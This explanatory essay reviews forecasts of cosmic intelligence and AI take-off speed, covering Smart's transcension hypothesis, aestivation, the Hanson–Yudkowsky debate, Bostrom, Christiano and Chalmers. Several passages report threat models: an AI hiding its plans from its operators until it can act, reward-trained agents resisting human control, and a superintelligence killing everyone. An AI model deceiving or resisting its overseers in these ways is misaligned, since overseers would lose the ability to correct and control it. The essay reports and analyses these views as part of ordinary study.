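That writer is John Smart, a futurist who founded an organisation for the study of accelerating change. He set out the framework in *Evo Devo Universe?* (Smart, 2009), a chapter of NASA's *Cosmos and Culture*, and described it as "speculative philosophy and systems theory", distinct from the established biology that inspired it. In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (Smart, 2011), published in *Acta Astronautica* in 2012, he applied the framework to the question of why we have detected no extraterrestrial civilisations. He also calls his idea the developmental singularity hypothesis.

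Smart's argument starts from a biological distinction between evolution and development. He uses "evolution" for the unpredictable part of biological change, in which organisms vary and the results depend on chance, and "development" for the predictable part, which takes an embryo through the same stages every time. Identical twins, for example, differ in many small details, yet both grow two eyes and go through puberty. Smart attributes development to a small, slowly changing set of genes, perhaps 2 to 5 per cent of the total in complex organisms.

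He then applies the distinction to the universe. Two universes that began with identical physical constants would produce different species, inventions and histories. But if the universe also develops, both would pass through the same milestones, such as stars, life and intelligent machines, in the same order.

Smart tries to work out where development leads by looking at where the most complex systems have been. They have occupied smaller and smaller regions, a trend he calls increasing locality. Early matter filled all of space. Complexity then appeared in galaxies, later in the habitable zones around certain stars, and then on single planets. Bacteria live miles down in the crust and miles up in the air, but more complex cells occupy a thinner layer. Human civilisation takes up even less room, with its leading edge in cities, and intelligent machines may need only a small part of a city.

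He makes the same claim for time, energy and matter as for space, and abbreviates the four to STEM. In STEM compression, each new leading system uses less of all four for a given amount of computation. Electronic circuits are smaller than nerve cells and switch millions of times faster. Chaisson's figures for energy flow per gram, which rise from stars to brains to machines, fit the idea that complex systems become denser.

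The densest possible object is a black hole, so Smart takes a black-hole-like state as the end of the trend. He lists several advantages of being there, including for computing, energy collection and travel into the future. Clocks run slowly near a black hole. If an observer hovers above the hole's edge at a height of 1 per cent of its radius, ten years pass outside for every year that passes for the observer. Black holes also merge over cosmic time, so civilisations that never met in ordinary space could meet there after a wait that seemed short to them.

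Smart calls this departure transcension. He thinks civilisations may settle neighbouring space for a while, as sea creatures once colonised the land, and he expects robots to spread through our solar system. But he thinks such expansions always stop at a local limit or when the next level of complexity appears. He regards a civilisation that stays in ordinary space as a developmental failure, and he expects such failures to be very rare.

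Astronomers could test some of his predictions:

- Stray radio and television signals from a young civilisation should stop once it enters its own technological singularity, without exception.
- Older civilisations should have lived nearer the centre of the Galaxy, where Earth-like planets formed one to three billion years earlier. Planets with signs of life should therefore be much rarer in that inner ring than farther out.
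- A few small regions may show brief broadcasts or modest engineering by immature civilisations, but mature ones should send nothing.

The last prediction has an ethical side, Smart argues, because a message from an advanced civilisation would push its receivers along the sender's path and so reduce the variety of what civilisations discover. If civilisations expect to meet and compare their knowledge later, they have a reason to leave one another alone until then. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) repeated his main idea that advanced intelligence everywhere may be fated to enter inner space.

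### From a trend to a destination

Much of the decrease in size from galaxies to cities follows from how Smart chose the items. Stars are parts of galaxies, planets orbit stars, life covers planets and cities belong to civilisations. Something that forms inside a larger thing has to be smaller than it. The list therefore shows that complex things form inside older structures, but not that they keep shrinking after they have formed. Human civilisation, for example, has spread over most of the Earth's land.

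His claim about computing has better evidence, because the resources needed for each calculation have fallen enormously. But total use needn't fall as a result. Quiggin's elasticity argument about spending on computers could also apply to energy and matter, in which case a civilisation that used each star more efficiently might want more stars.

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that the maximum number of operations a system can perform each second depends on its energy, not its size. A kilogram of matter allows about 5 × 10^50, whether it fills a litre or collapses into a black hole. Compression shortens the distance that signals travel, which helps when every part of a computer must work on one problem, but it doesn't raise this limit. More operations require more mass, so a civilisation that wants them has a reason to expand. Time also runs more slowly near a black hole, which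 is a disadvantage for a civilisation with rivals. Where it runs at a tenth of the normal rate, rivals farther away would get ten years of work done in each of that civilisation's years.

Clément Vidal, a philosopher who has worked with Smart, gives a different reason to look inward. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, he argues that there is more to explore at small scales than at large ones. The observable universe is about 27 powers of ten larger than a metre, while the Planck length, where known physics stops, is about 35 powers of ten smaller. Small machines also avoid the long delays that the speed of light imposes on large ones. But a wider range of sizes does not mean more resources, since a cubic metre contains the same energy however finely it is divided.

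The largest gap in the argument is between observing a trend and showing that it is part of a developmental process. Biologists can say that an embryo is developing towards an adult because they have seen many embryos grow up and can trace the genes that guide them. Smart names two ways to predict development: a good physical model of it and experience of earlier cycles. Observers have neither for the universe, and the one case they have is still in progress. They can extrapolate a trend from it, but they have no grounds for saying that the universe is developing towards a particular end as an embryo does.

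Smart answers that the universe may belong to a line of universes that reproduce. ProSocial World (2016) describes the best-known theory of this kind, the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that each black hole produces a new universe. If the new universes inherit slightly altered physical constants, those that make many black holes will have the most descendants. That would supply the missing cycles and give black holes a special role.

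Nobody has observed a second universe, though. As a test of his theory, Smolin originally predicted that no neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star, would be much heavier than 1.6 Suns, but astronomers have since measured several of about two. The theory also doesn't require intelligence, because stars make black holes without it. To derive transcension from Smolin's theory, Smart has to assume that intelligence increases the number of descendant universes or passes something on to them, and he has no evidence for either.

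### One defector is enough

Even if civilisations do tend to turn inward, this would explain an empty sky only if there were almost no exceptions. Armstrong and Sandberg discuss Smart's paper as an example of a convergence hypothesis, which explains the silence by saying that all civilisations end up behaving alike. They point out that the tendency would have to hold for every group within a civilisation, whatever its values, and for every civilisation, even though most have never been in contact.

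If each of the 2.6 million galaxies within reach had produced just one civilisation, and each civilisation had a one-in-a-million chance of expanding instead of withdrawing, two or three would still expand on average, and one is enough to occupy the Milky Way. The more common intelligent life is, the fewer exceptions the tendency to withdraw can have. Smart wants life to be common, so his hypothesis requires almost no exceptions, which is a demanding condition.

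Smart draws an analogy with biological development, in which he says serious failures are rare at a late stage, but cancer suggests otherwise. Hanson and colleagues note that about 40 per cent of people develop cancer, although it usually takes six or seven rare mutations in a single one of the body's roughly 30 trillion cells. Smart's explanation requires that no unit escape developmental control and spread through everything around it, as a cancer does. Bodies still fail to prevent cancer after hundreds of millions of years of selection against it.

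Civilisations could all behave alike without a law of development if the first one to expand left machines everywhere to stop later ones from spreading. This requires one decision rather than millions of independent ones. Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilisation that spreads in only two or three generations of copying could plausibly keep its machines to a single policy. This would explain why we see no signs of other civilisations, but it is incompatible with the claim that every civilisation withdraws, because the first must have expanded.

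### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, built this kind of enforcement into a third forecast. They suggested that old civilisations have already spread widely and are now aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season as other animals hibernate through a cold one. The reason is the cost of computing. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information requires an energy of at least

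E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that take up the heat. A computer can avoid most erasures by running reversibly, so that each step can be undone. It still makes occasional errors, and it has to erase bits to correct them.

The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. It cools as the universe expands and will settle at about 2.7 × 10^-30 degrees in 1.4 trillion years. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a joule, which can erase 4 × 10^22 bits today, could erase 10^30 times as many then. By that reckoning, converting the mass of the Earth to energy then would allow more computation than converting the whole observable universe now.

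Sandberg and colleagues consider a smaller gain more realistic. After about 270 billion years, at a hundred-millionth of a degree, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors, and stopping there gives a roughly 300 million-fold gain. Near the final temperature, a civilisation 50 million parsecs in radius would also need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure.

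The hypothesis assumes that some civilisations arose long before ours, spread over large volumes, learned to coordinate and became able to defend their territory. It also assumes that a reasonable share of them choose to aestivate and that their sleep is nearly invisible. Because a sleeper could lose its resources to latecomers, Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave guardian machines behind. The guardians would use force to stop young civilisations from launching replicators.

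A civilisation that saves matter for later should also prevent its waste, and astronomers could observe some of those efforts. Colliding galaxies can scatter gas, stars and dark matter into empty space. Moving a galaxy out of the way over a billion years would take about 500 trillion times the power of the Sun. Astronomers see no galaxies being moved to avoid collisions, or to stop the expansion of space from separating superclusters. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any aestivators near us either have no interest in anything outside their own galaxy or supercluster, or spread widely but care little whether their distant settlements stay in contact. They recommend searching for places where galaxies lose less matter than they should, and for clusters heavier than standard cosmology predicts.

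In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Bennett, Hanson and Riedel disputed the reason for waiting until the universe is colder. Charles Bennett had shown in 1973 how reversible computers could work, and Hanson is the economist who modelled loud civilisations. They argued that erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, somewhere else, and that the temperature of the background radiation matters only if the entropy has to go into that radiation.

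Today it doesn't have to, because the universe is full of objects at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasure and put the disorder into the cold one until the two reach the same temperature. Each bit of unused order allows one bit to be erased, whatever the date, so a civilisation that works this way now gives up nothing in the future.

Waiting begins to pay only when everything within reach has come to the same temperature T_R and the colder background, at temperature T, is the only contrast left. The number of bits that the civilisation can then erase is

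N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

where C is the heat capacity of its matter. If the background is a tenth as hot as the matter, the second bracket equals 6.7. At a hundredth it equals 94, so patience at that stage multiplies the result by 14. Even then, the civilisation could trap some of the cold radiation in a large container and use it as a new place for disorder, without waiting. It would do better still with more matter, so the cooling of the universe is one more incentive to expand.

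This rebuttal is convincing because it uses only basic thermodynamics and Sandberg confirmed that it summarised his argument fairly. But Bennett and colleagues had to turn an informal argument into a simple model, and they allow that the real expansion of space might overturn both sides' conclusions. Although they haven't ruled out that some civilisations wait, one that wants as much computation as possible would first take control of all the matter it can reach and use it up, which is hard to reconcile with a sky full of untouched stars.

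### Last's question about human existence

Cadell Last, a philosopher, starts from the same cosmic sequence but asks what a technological singularity would mean for human existence. *Cosmic Evolutionary Philosophy and a Dialectical Approach to Technological Singularity* (Last, 2018) describes a universe with a single origin that has organised itself, through sudden changes in kind, from subatomic particles to a global civilisation. Futurists expect the singularity to be the next such change.

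His approach is dialectical, meaning that he looks for change in the conflict between ideas and their movement towards a higher unity. In his account, changes in ideas cause the singularity by changing what people collectively hold to be objectively true. Whether reality achieves that unity depends on the collective action of many human observers. People's choices therefore help to determine the outcome, whereas in Smart's account they affect only the details.

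Last gives no dates, quantities or predictions about the sky, so nobody can check his forecast as they can check the others. But his question exposes an assumption that most of the others make. Kurzweil, Smart and Sandberg assume that advanced minds will want more computation, or at least that it is a means to almost anything they could want. Sandberg and colleagues concede that their argument fails if a civilisation can turn energy into something valuable without computing, and that some civilisations might be satisfied with what they have at home. Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, goes further, arguing that an intellect with perfect memory and unlimited capacity would not need technology at all.

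### What the silent sky can settle

The accounts differ on what intelligence maximises, and each relies on a different premise:

| Account | What intelligence maximises | What people would see | Premise that carries the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's sixth epoch | Intelligence in all available matter | Large-scale engineering, unless people are the first | Growth continues until physics stops it |
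| Armstrong and Sandberg | Any goal that resources serve, including safety | Possibly nothing, since probes can spread discreetly | At least one group somewhere wants to expand |
| Hanson and colleagues | Nothing by design, but selection favours expansion | Nothing until shortly before arrival | Humanity's date is typical of loud civilisations' origins |
| Smart | Computation per unit of space, time, energy and matter | Signals that stop, and few living planets near the Galaxy's centre | The universe develops as an embryo does |
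| Sandberg and colleagues | Total computation over all time | Galaxies that lose unusually little matter | Disorder must go into the background radiation |
| Last | A higher unity of ideas | No prediction | Ideas drive the transition |

Astronomers have looked for the most visible kind of expansion. A civilisation that used most of a galaxy's starlight would have to release that energy as heat, which would make the galaxy glow in the infrared. In 2015, Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues reported that none of about 100,000 galaxies observed by NASA's WISE satellite was turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat. This counts against galaxy-wide engineering in our neighbourhood, but a civilisation that used a few per cent of the light could have escaped notice.

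The result is weaker evidence for withdrawal or waiting over expansion than it may seem. Every account in the table is compatible with a silent sky, and some were designed to explain it. The simplest alternative, that there is nobody else, is compatible with it too. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, replaced single guesses about the origin of life and intelligence with the full range of values that scientists consider possible. It put the probability that people are alone in the Galaxy at between 53 and 99.6 per cent, and the probability that they are alone in the observable universe at between 39 and 85 per cent. If that is right, the silence needs no special explanation, and Smart's hypothesis loses its main indirect support.

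His direct tests have not started. Astronomers can't see signals stop until they detect some, and they have found none. They also can't count living planets near the centre of the Galaxy until they can identify signs of life thousands of light years away, and they have yet to confirm any on a much closer planet. Hanson's model is easier to start testing. Hanson and colleagues predict that if the regions loud civilisations control look only slightly different from the rest of space, many long circular arcs will appear across the sky where those regions end.

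Telescopes might also be unable to detect expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes Hanson's assumption that spreading civilisations change the look of space, and argues that autonomous machines could spread without using energy on the scale of a galaxy. That would make small artefacts near Earth a better search target than distant glowing galaxies. The paper takes up an earlier proposal by Davies and Wagner to search photographs of the Moon for alien technology. A single old probe there would show that another civilisation had existed. It would be weaker evidence against Smart's view that nearly all civilisations withdraw, because he allows young ones a short period of exploration, but machines from many civilisations would be hard to reconcile with that view.

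## From 2008: how fast machine intelligence would pass the human level

Forecasts about the far future of space start after machines have far surpassed people. For anyone alive during the transition, its speed matters more. A take-off lasting decades would give governments and companies time to notice and correct mistakes, while one lasting a week would not, and might leave a single project in control of the outcome. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had exchanged messages on the subject in 1996, argued about it at length in 2008. Both expected enormous change, but Hanson thought it would spread through the whole economy, while Yudkowsky thought one project would leave everyone else behind.

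### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's working paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fitted growth curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred output from population, since most people in the past lived close to subsistence. A hyperbola like the one in the 1960 doomsday paper fitted poorly. The best one went to infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10 per cent on average, compared with less than 2 per cent for a few exponentials joined together.

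He therefore saw history as a series of economies, or growth modes, each of which doubled at a steady rate until a much faster one took over. He gave rounded figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008):

| Economy | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous economy | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
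| Industry | 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 |

He wrote that if the next change sped up growth by a similar factor, the world economy would double every week to every month. That range is shorter than the factors of 60 to 250 imply, since dividing a 15-year doubling time by them gives about three weeks to three months. The shorter range seems to come from his working paper, in which industrial growth is still accelerating towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. Applied to that figure, the speed-ups in his preferred model give doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

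That model combines an old economy x and a new one y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, the total is the sum of the two economies. A larger value makes the switch more abrupt, because the total stays close to whichever economy is bigger, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson's fit gave a = 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the switch to industry, which also improved farming. The choice of model matters a great deal. Simple addition fits the data almost as well, but it needs an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time and gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years.

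"Two weeks" also sounds much more exact than the evidence supports. Only two transitions between economies have happened. Hanson got a third speed-up by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, though he admitted that this is not obviously growth in output. The maximum brain size doubled about every 34 million years. In his preferred model, the three speed-ups are roughly 160-fold, 240-fold and 150-fold. If they are random draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard 95 per cent prediction for the next speed-up runs from about 50-fold to 650-fold, or a doubling time of half a week to seven weeks. Without brain growth, the same calculation gives a range from no speed-up to nearly 40,000-fold.

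Hanson's dates are even less certain. When he fitted the preferred model only to data up to 1900, it put the industrial transition forty years later than the full data did and predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century instead of the actual 37-fold. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings as the foraging or farming era, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996. Another version of Hanson's abstract says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. *A note on historical economic growth*, on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, says that the history could equally reflect continuous acceleration. If so, there is no reason to expect another jump of a similar size.

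Hanson also proposed a cause. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace most workers would affect the whole economy, while even spectacular progress in one industry would not. He expected such machines to be emulations, computer copies of particular human brains. Companies could make new workers far faster than parents and schools can raise them. The cost of a worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and as the economy grew, more money would go into improving computers. None of this requires a machine more intelligent than a person, so Hanson could take seriously an economy that doubles every few weeks while doubting that one machine would far surpass the rest.

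### One project or many

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their 2008 exchange, most of which had appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for at the time. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden leap in capability. He expected a project to build a machine that could redesign itself after a few deep insights into how minds work. He thought the machine might then go from an unremarkable level to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours.

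His best argument was that human brains produced all the smooth growth in economic history, so that growth is weak evidence about machines that redesign themselves. This also counts against Kurzweil's curves. He also pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain produced a species that could go to the Moon.

Hanson replied with a thought experiment about a company called UberTool, whose tools are especially good for making tools. The company plans to keep them to itself until it has outgrown the rest of the world. Investors would be right to doubt the plan, because the company's tools would depend on thousands of improvements made elsewhere. Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart's team deliberately used its own tools to build better ones. The tools were excellent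 and the world eventually adopted many of them, but the team did not race ahead of everyone else.

Hanson had given the general reason in the IEEE Spectrum article, published some months before the debate. He argued that most innovation consists of small gains that builders and users discover in practice, and that equal improvements to one part of a complex system help the whole less and less. He expected AI developers to buy, sell and copy improvements, so they would all advance at similar speeds.

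Exponential and hyperbolic growth show why speed and concentration are connected. Suppose one project is six months behind another and they share nothing. If both grow exponentially at 10 per cent a year, the leader stays 5 per cent ahead. If both follow the same hyperbola, with the leader reaching infinity after ten years, the lead starts at 5 per cent and grows to 50 per cent after nine years. Five weeks before the end, the leader is six times as capable as the follower. A small lead therefore becomes decisive if growth is steep enough. But if the follower can copy the leader's improvements as they appear, the gap stays small on any curve. Engelbart's case is good evidence that improvements usually leak, but it is less useful for judging how much could leak if the whole process took a few weeks.

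Yudkowsky later tried to make the disagreement more precise. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked what returns come from investing thought in making larger, faster or better-designed minds. He examined evidence from Moore's law, chess programs and human evolution, and proposed that each side write down the return curves it believes in and say which ones history rules out. He argued that because brain tissue uses a lot of energy, natural selection wouldn't have kept enlarging our ancestors' brains if each addition had brought sharply smaller benefits. He treated Hanson's economy of emulations as a separate subject, since it need not contain anyone smarter than people today.

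The evolutionary evidence makes it unlikely that returns fall steeply just below the human level. But larger brains may have been useful mainly because they helped people learn from one another, which would support Hanson's emphasis on sharing. The evidence also extends only up to the human level, while the dispute is about what happens above it.

### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, expressed the speed of take-off as a fraction in *Superintelligence* (2014):

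rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and the machine itself put into improving the machine, adjusted for their skill. Recalcitrance is the machine's resistance to improvement. Bostrom also sorted take-offs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts, his slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days.

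A small example shows how the fraction works. Let I be the machine's intelligence, with I = 1 at the human level, and let the machine contribute effort equal to I. Its human designers contribute a constant effort of 1. Then

dI/dt = (1 + I)/R

where the resistance R is the time the designers alone would need to raise I by one. At the start, people and machine contribute equally. Bostrom called this point the crossover, because the machine does most of the work from then on. The time it takes to reach I = 100 depends on what happens to R:

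| Resistance at the start | As I doubles, resistance | Time from 1 to 100 | Bostrom's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | doubles | 190 years | slow |
| 2 years | stays the same | 7.8 years | moderate |
| 2 years | halves | 16 months | moderate |
| 10 days | halves | 7 days | fast |

In every row the machine's effort grows a hundredfold, but the take-off can last two centuries or a week. In the 16-month case, growth is hyperbolic at high values of I, and intelligence would become infinite about a week after reaching 100. Even this isn't a fast take-off in Bostrom's sense, which also requires resistance to be so low at the outset that the human designers could have added a whole human level in ten days.

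Bostrom gave reasons why machine intelligence might pass the human level quickly. Developers might have everything in place except one crucial idea. They might also have far more computing power than the first human-level program needs, and could immediately use the excess to run the program faster or make copies. A machine that had just learned to read well could absorb entire libraries. He thought a take-off, if it happened, would probably be explosive.

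That judgement about resistance does not come from the formula. Nobody can measure recalcitrance directly. A modeller has to calculate it by dividing the effort by the speed of improvement, so the formula will fit any take-off after the fact. It is also unclear what it means for a machine to be a hundred times as intelligent as a person. The formula does help sort arguments, because it shows that someone who expects a fast take-off must explain why improvement would stay easy, and philosophers still dispute whether it would.

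### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), proposed defining take-off speed by economic statistics instead of a scale of intelligence. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he calls a take-off slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

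"Slow" is a misleading word for this. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, about six times the usual rate. A take-off could pass the test and still be over within a few years, which makes it moderate by Bostrom's standard. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which machines can replace people at any task and their output triples every year. Suppose people produce 100 units a year:

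| Year | Machine output | Total output | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this take-off is slow. Three years before the economy doubles in a single year, it is still growing no faster than a fast-growing country does in a good year. If machine output grew tenfold each year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when machines produced only an eighth as much as people, and the take-off would be fast. Hanson's transition is a borderline case. He wrote that if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable change.

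*Arguments about fast takeoff* summarises why Christiano expected a slow take-off. He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so somebody would build a worse version of human-level AI first, and it would have almost as large an impact as the real thing. Powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. He thought this argument had held up very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

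He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that a worse machine will improve itself slowly before any machine improves itself quickly. He thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between chimpanzees and people, because chimpanzees are useless at science rather than slightly worse at it. But he argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, while engineers will select AI systems for being useful at every stage.

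Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that a system with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect. For example, an AI that could hide most of its plans from its operators would have every reason to wait, while one that could hide all of them might act. He also thought regulation and habit would keep weaker systems from changing the economy much. He noted that researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but approval and manufacturing take far longer. He expected economic growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone.

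The vaccine example is a good objection to the second part of Christiano's argument, because useful technology often takes decades to show up in economic statistics. The same delays would hold back a much stronger AI unless it could bypass human institutions altogether. Yudkowsky believes it could, and most of his confidence in a sudden break depends on that belief. The two men's views were also closer than the labels suggest, as Christiano still put the chance of a fast take-off at about one in three, Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his account of their debate.

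### What large models have shown

The progress of large models supports the first part of Christiano's argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) breaks it down into several steady trends. The computation used to train leading models had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, and Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after the main training were worth another factor of three. Together these had the same effect as increasing training computation more than thirtyfold a year. No single discovery accounts for this. Each model followed a slightly worse one that people were already using, and several companies have stayed within months of one another.

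Steady inputs have still produced rapid changes in what the models can do. In early 2023, the best models did little better than guessing on a test of difficult science questions. Two years later, the best models outscored people who had or were studying for doctorates in the relevant sciences. This resembles Sandberg's sketch of machines that improve steadily but seem to rush through the narrow range of human ability. Yudkowsky can also point out that one general recipe, applied at increasing scale, made machines competent in many fields at once.

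Hanson's record is mixed. He was right that many contributors would push the field forward and that their ideas would spread. But in 2008 he thought copying the brain was the best chance of reaching human-level machines within a century, and large language models have come much closer than any emulation. His forecast that scanners and computers would be good enough for emulation within a few decades could still come true, but emulation is no longer the obvious route.

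The economic part of Christiano's forecast has done less well so far. The world economy still grows at roughly 3 per cent a year, although AI systems now write software and do advanced mathematics. If growth doesn't rise soon, AI could improve gradually and still produce a fast take-off by his test, because weaker systems would not have had time to double the economy.

None of this settles what happens after machines take over research. People have directed the research so far, and Yudkowsky never claimed that progress must be sudden before machines can redesign themselves. Evidence about what happens after that is only beginning to appear. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that OpenAI was using AI to speed up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

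### Christiano's warning of September 2026

A day after Kahn's report, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI. He had led alignment research at the company until 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

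Christiano's reasoning was close to the intelligence explosion argument that he had once tried to moderate. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own estimate was several months to several years. He thought the automated researchers might then improve one another quickly enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Algorithms could advance more in six months than they had in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and he believed the result would be superintelligence. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to resist human control. He thought recent incidents showed that this danger was no longer only theoretical.

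Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) contrasted the statement with his long-standing belief that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, since he had always allowed a substantial chance of a fast take-off, and his "slow" take-off was never slow in the ordinary sense. The statement doesn't mention his old test, but the scenario it describes would probably fail it. If automation came in early 2028 and superintelligence six months later, world output would have to double between 2024 and 2028 for the four-year doubling to come before the one-year doubling, and ordinary growth in 2025 and 2026 has made that almost impossible. The take-off could still count as slow if the factories and power stations needed to use the machines' ideas took years to build, which would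 delay the one-year doubling.

Christiano put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. Together, these figures imply a risk of about 6 per cent in each of the second and third years, if nothing has gone wrong by then. He described his figures as subjective beliefs about the size of the problem and said he had no model precise enough to produce stable estimates.

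## From 2010: whether an intelligence explosion would follow at all

Christiano's warning assumes that automated researchers would keep improving one another despite diminishing returns, a claim many critics reject. Good took this for granted in 1965. In 2010 Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in numbered steps, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong.

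### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. Leaving out his time limits and exceptions, the argument is:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

He gave two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have it, should be able to do it much faster. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, which let him set aside whether such a machine would be conscious.

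Premise 2 requires people to build the first AI with what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Today's language models came from a learning method that developers have extended many times, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

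Chalmers based premise 3 on Good's reasoning that a machine better at design than its makers could improve on itself, and he applied that reasoning to each new machine in turn.

An endless series of improvements is not enough, though, because each could be smaller than the last. Chalmers therefore needed what he called a proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, the thesis has to hold only for the generations it takes to get there.

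### Gains that continue and gains that fade

Chalmers illustrated how the thesis might fail with a series in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Here is that series beside a constant gain of 10 per cent and two cases in between, all starting from an intelligence of 1:

| Generations | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is 99% of the last | Each gain is 90% of the last | Each gain is half the last |
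|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.49 | 1.88 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 45 | 2.64 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 460 | 2.65 | 1.21 |
| Limit | none | about 17,000 | 2.65 | 1.21 |

Intelligence passes 100 in the 49th generation if the gain is constant, but never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point if each gain is half the previous one.

The middle columns show that diminishing returns do not necessarily prevent an explosion. If each gain is 99 per cent of the one before, growth eventually stops, but only after intelligence has passed 100 in the 65th generation and reached about 17,000. If each gain is 90 per cent of the one before, no machine ever becomes even three times as intelligent as the first. So both critics and believers have to show how quickly returns diminish.

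Chalmers thought a 10 per cent gain would probably lead to breakthroughs that made the next gain much larger. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He wrote that their abilities differed by a relatively small amount, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, found two faults with this example. It comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement. It also equates intelligence with skill at design, when some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms are fair, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no direct support in Chalmers's article.

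Chalmers acknowledged that diminishing returns might be the most serious obstacle within the process. He suggested that if intelligence stopped rising, a large increase in speed could still produce some of the effects of an explosion. He also allowed that systems might get better at designing machines without getting much better at things people care about, such as solving scientific or social problems.

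He thought a lack of will was the most likely obstacle. People might ban the research, or the first AI+ might decide that creating a more intelligent successor was against its interests. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not impose one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build the machine first.

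### Chollet's case against explosions

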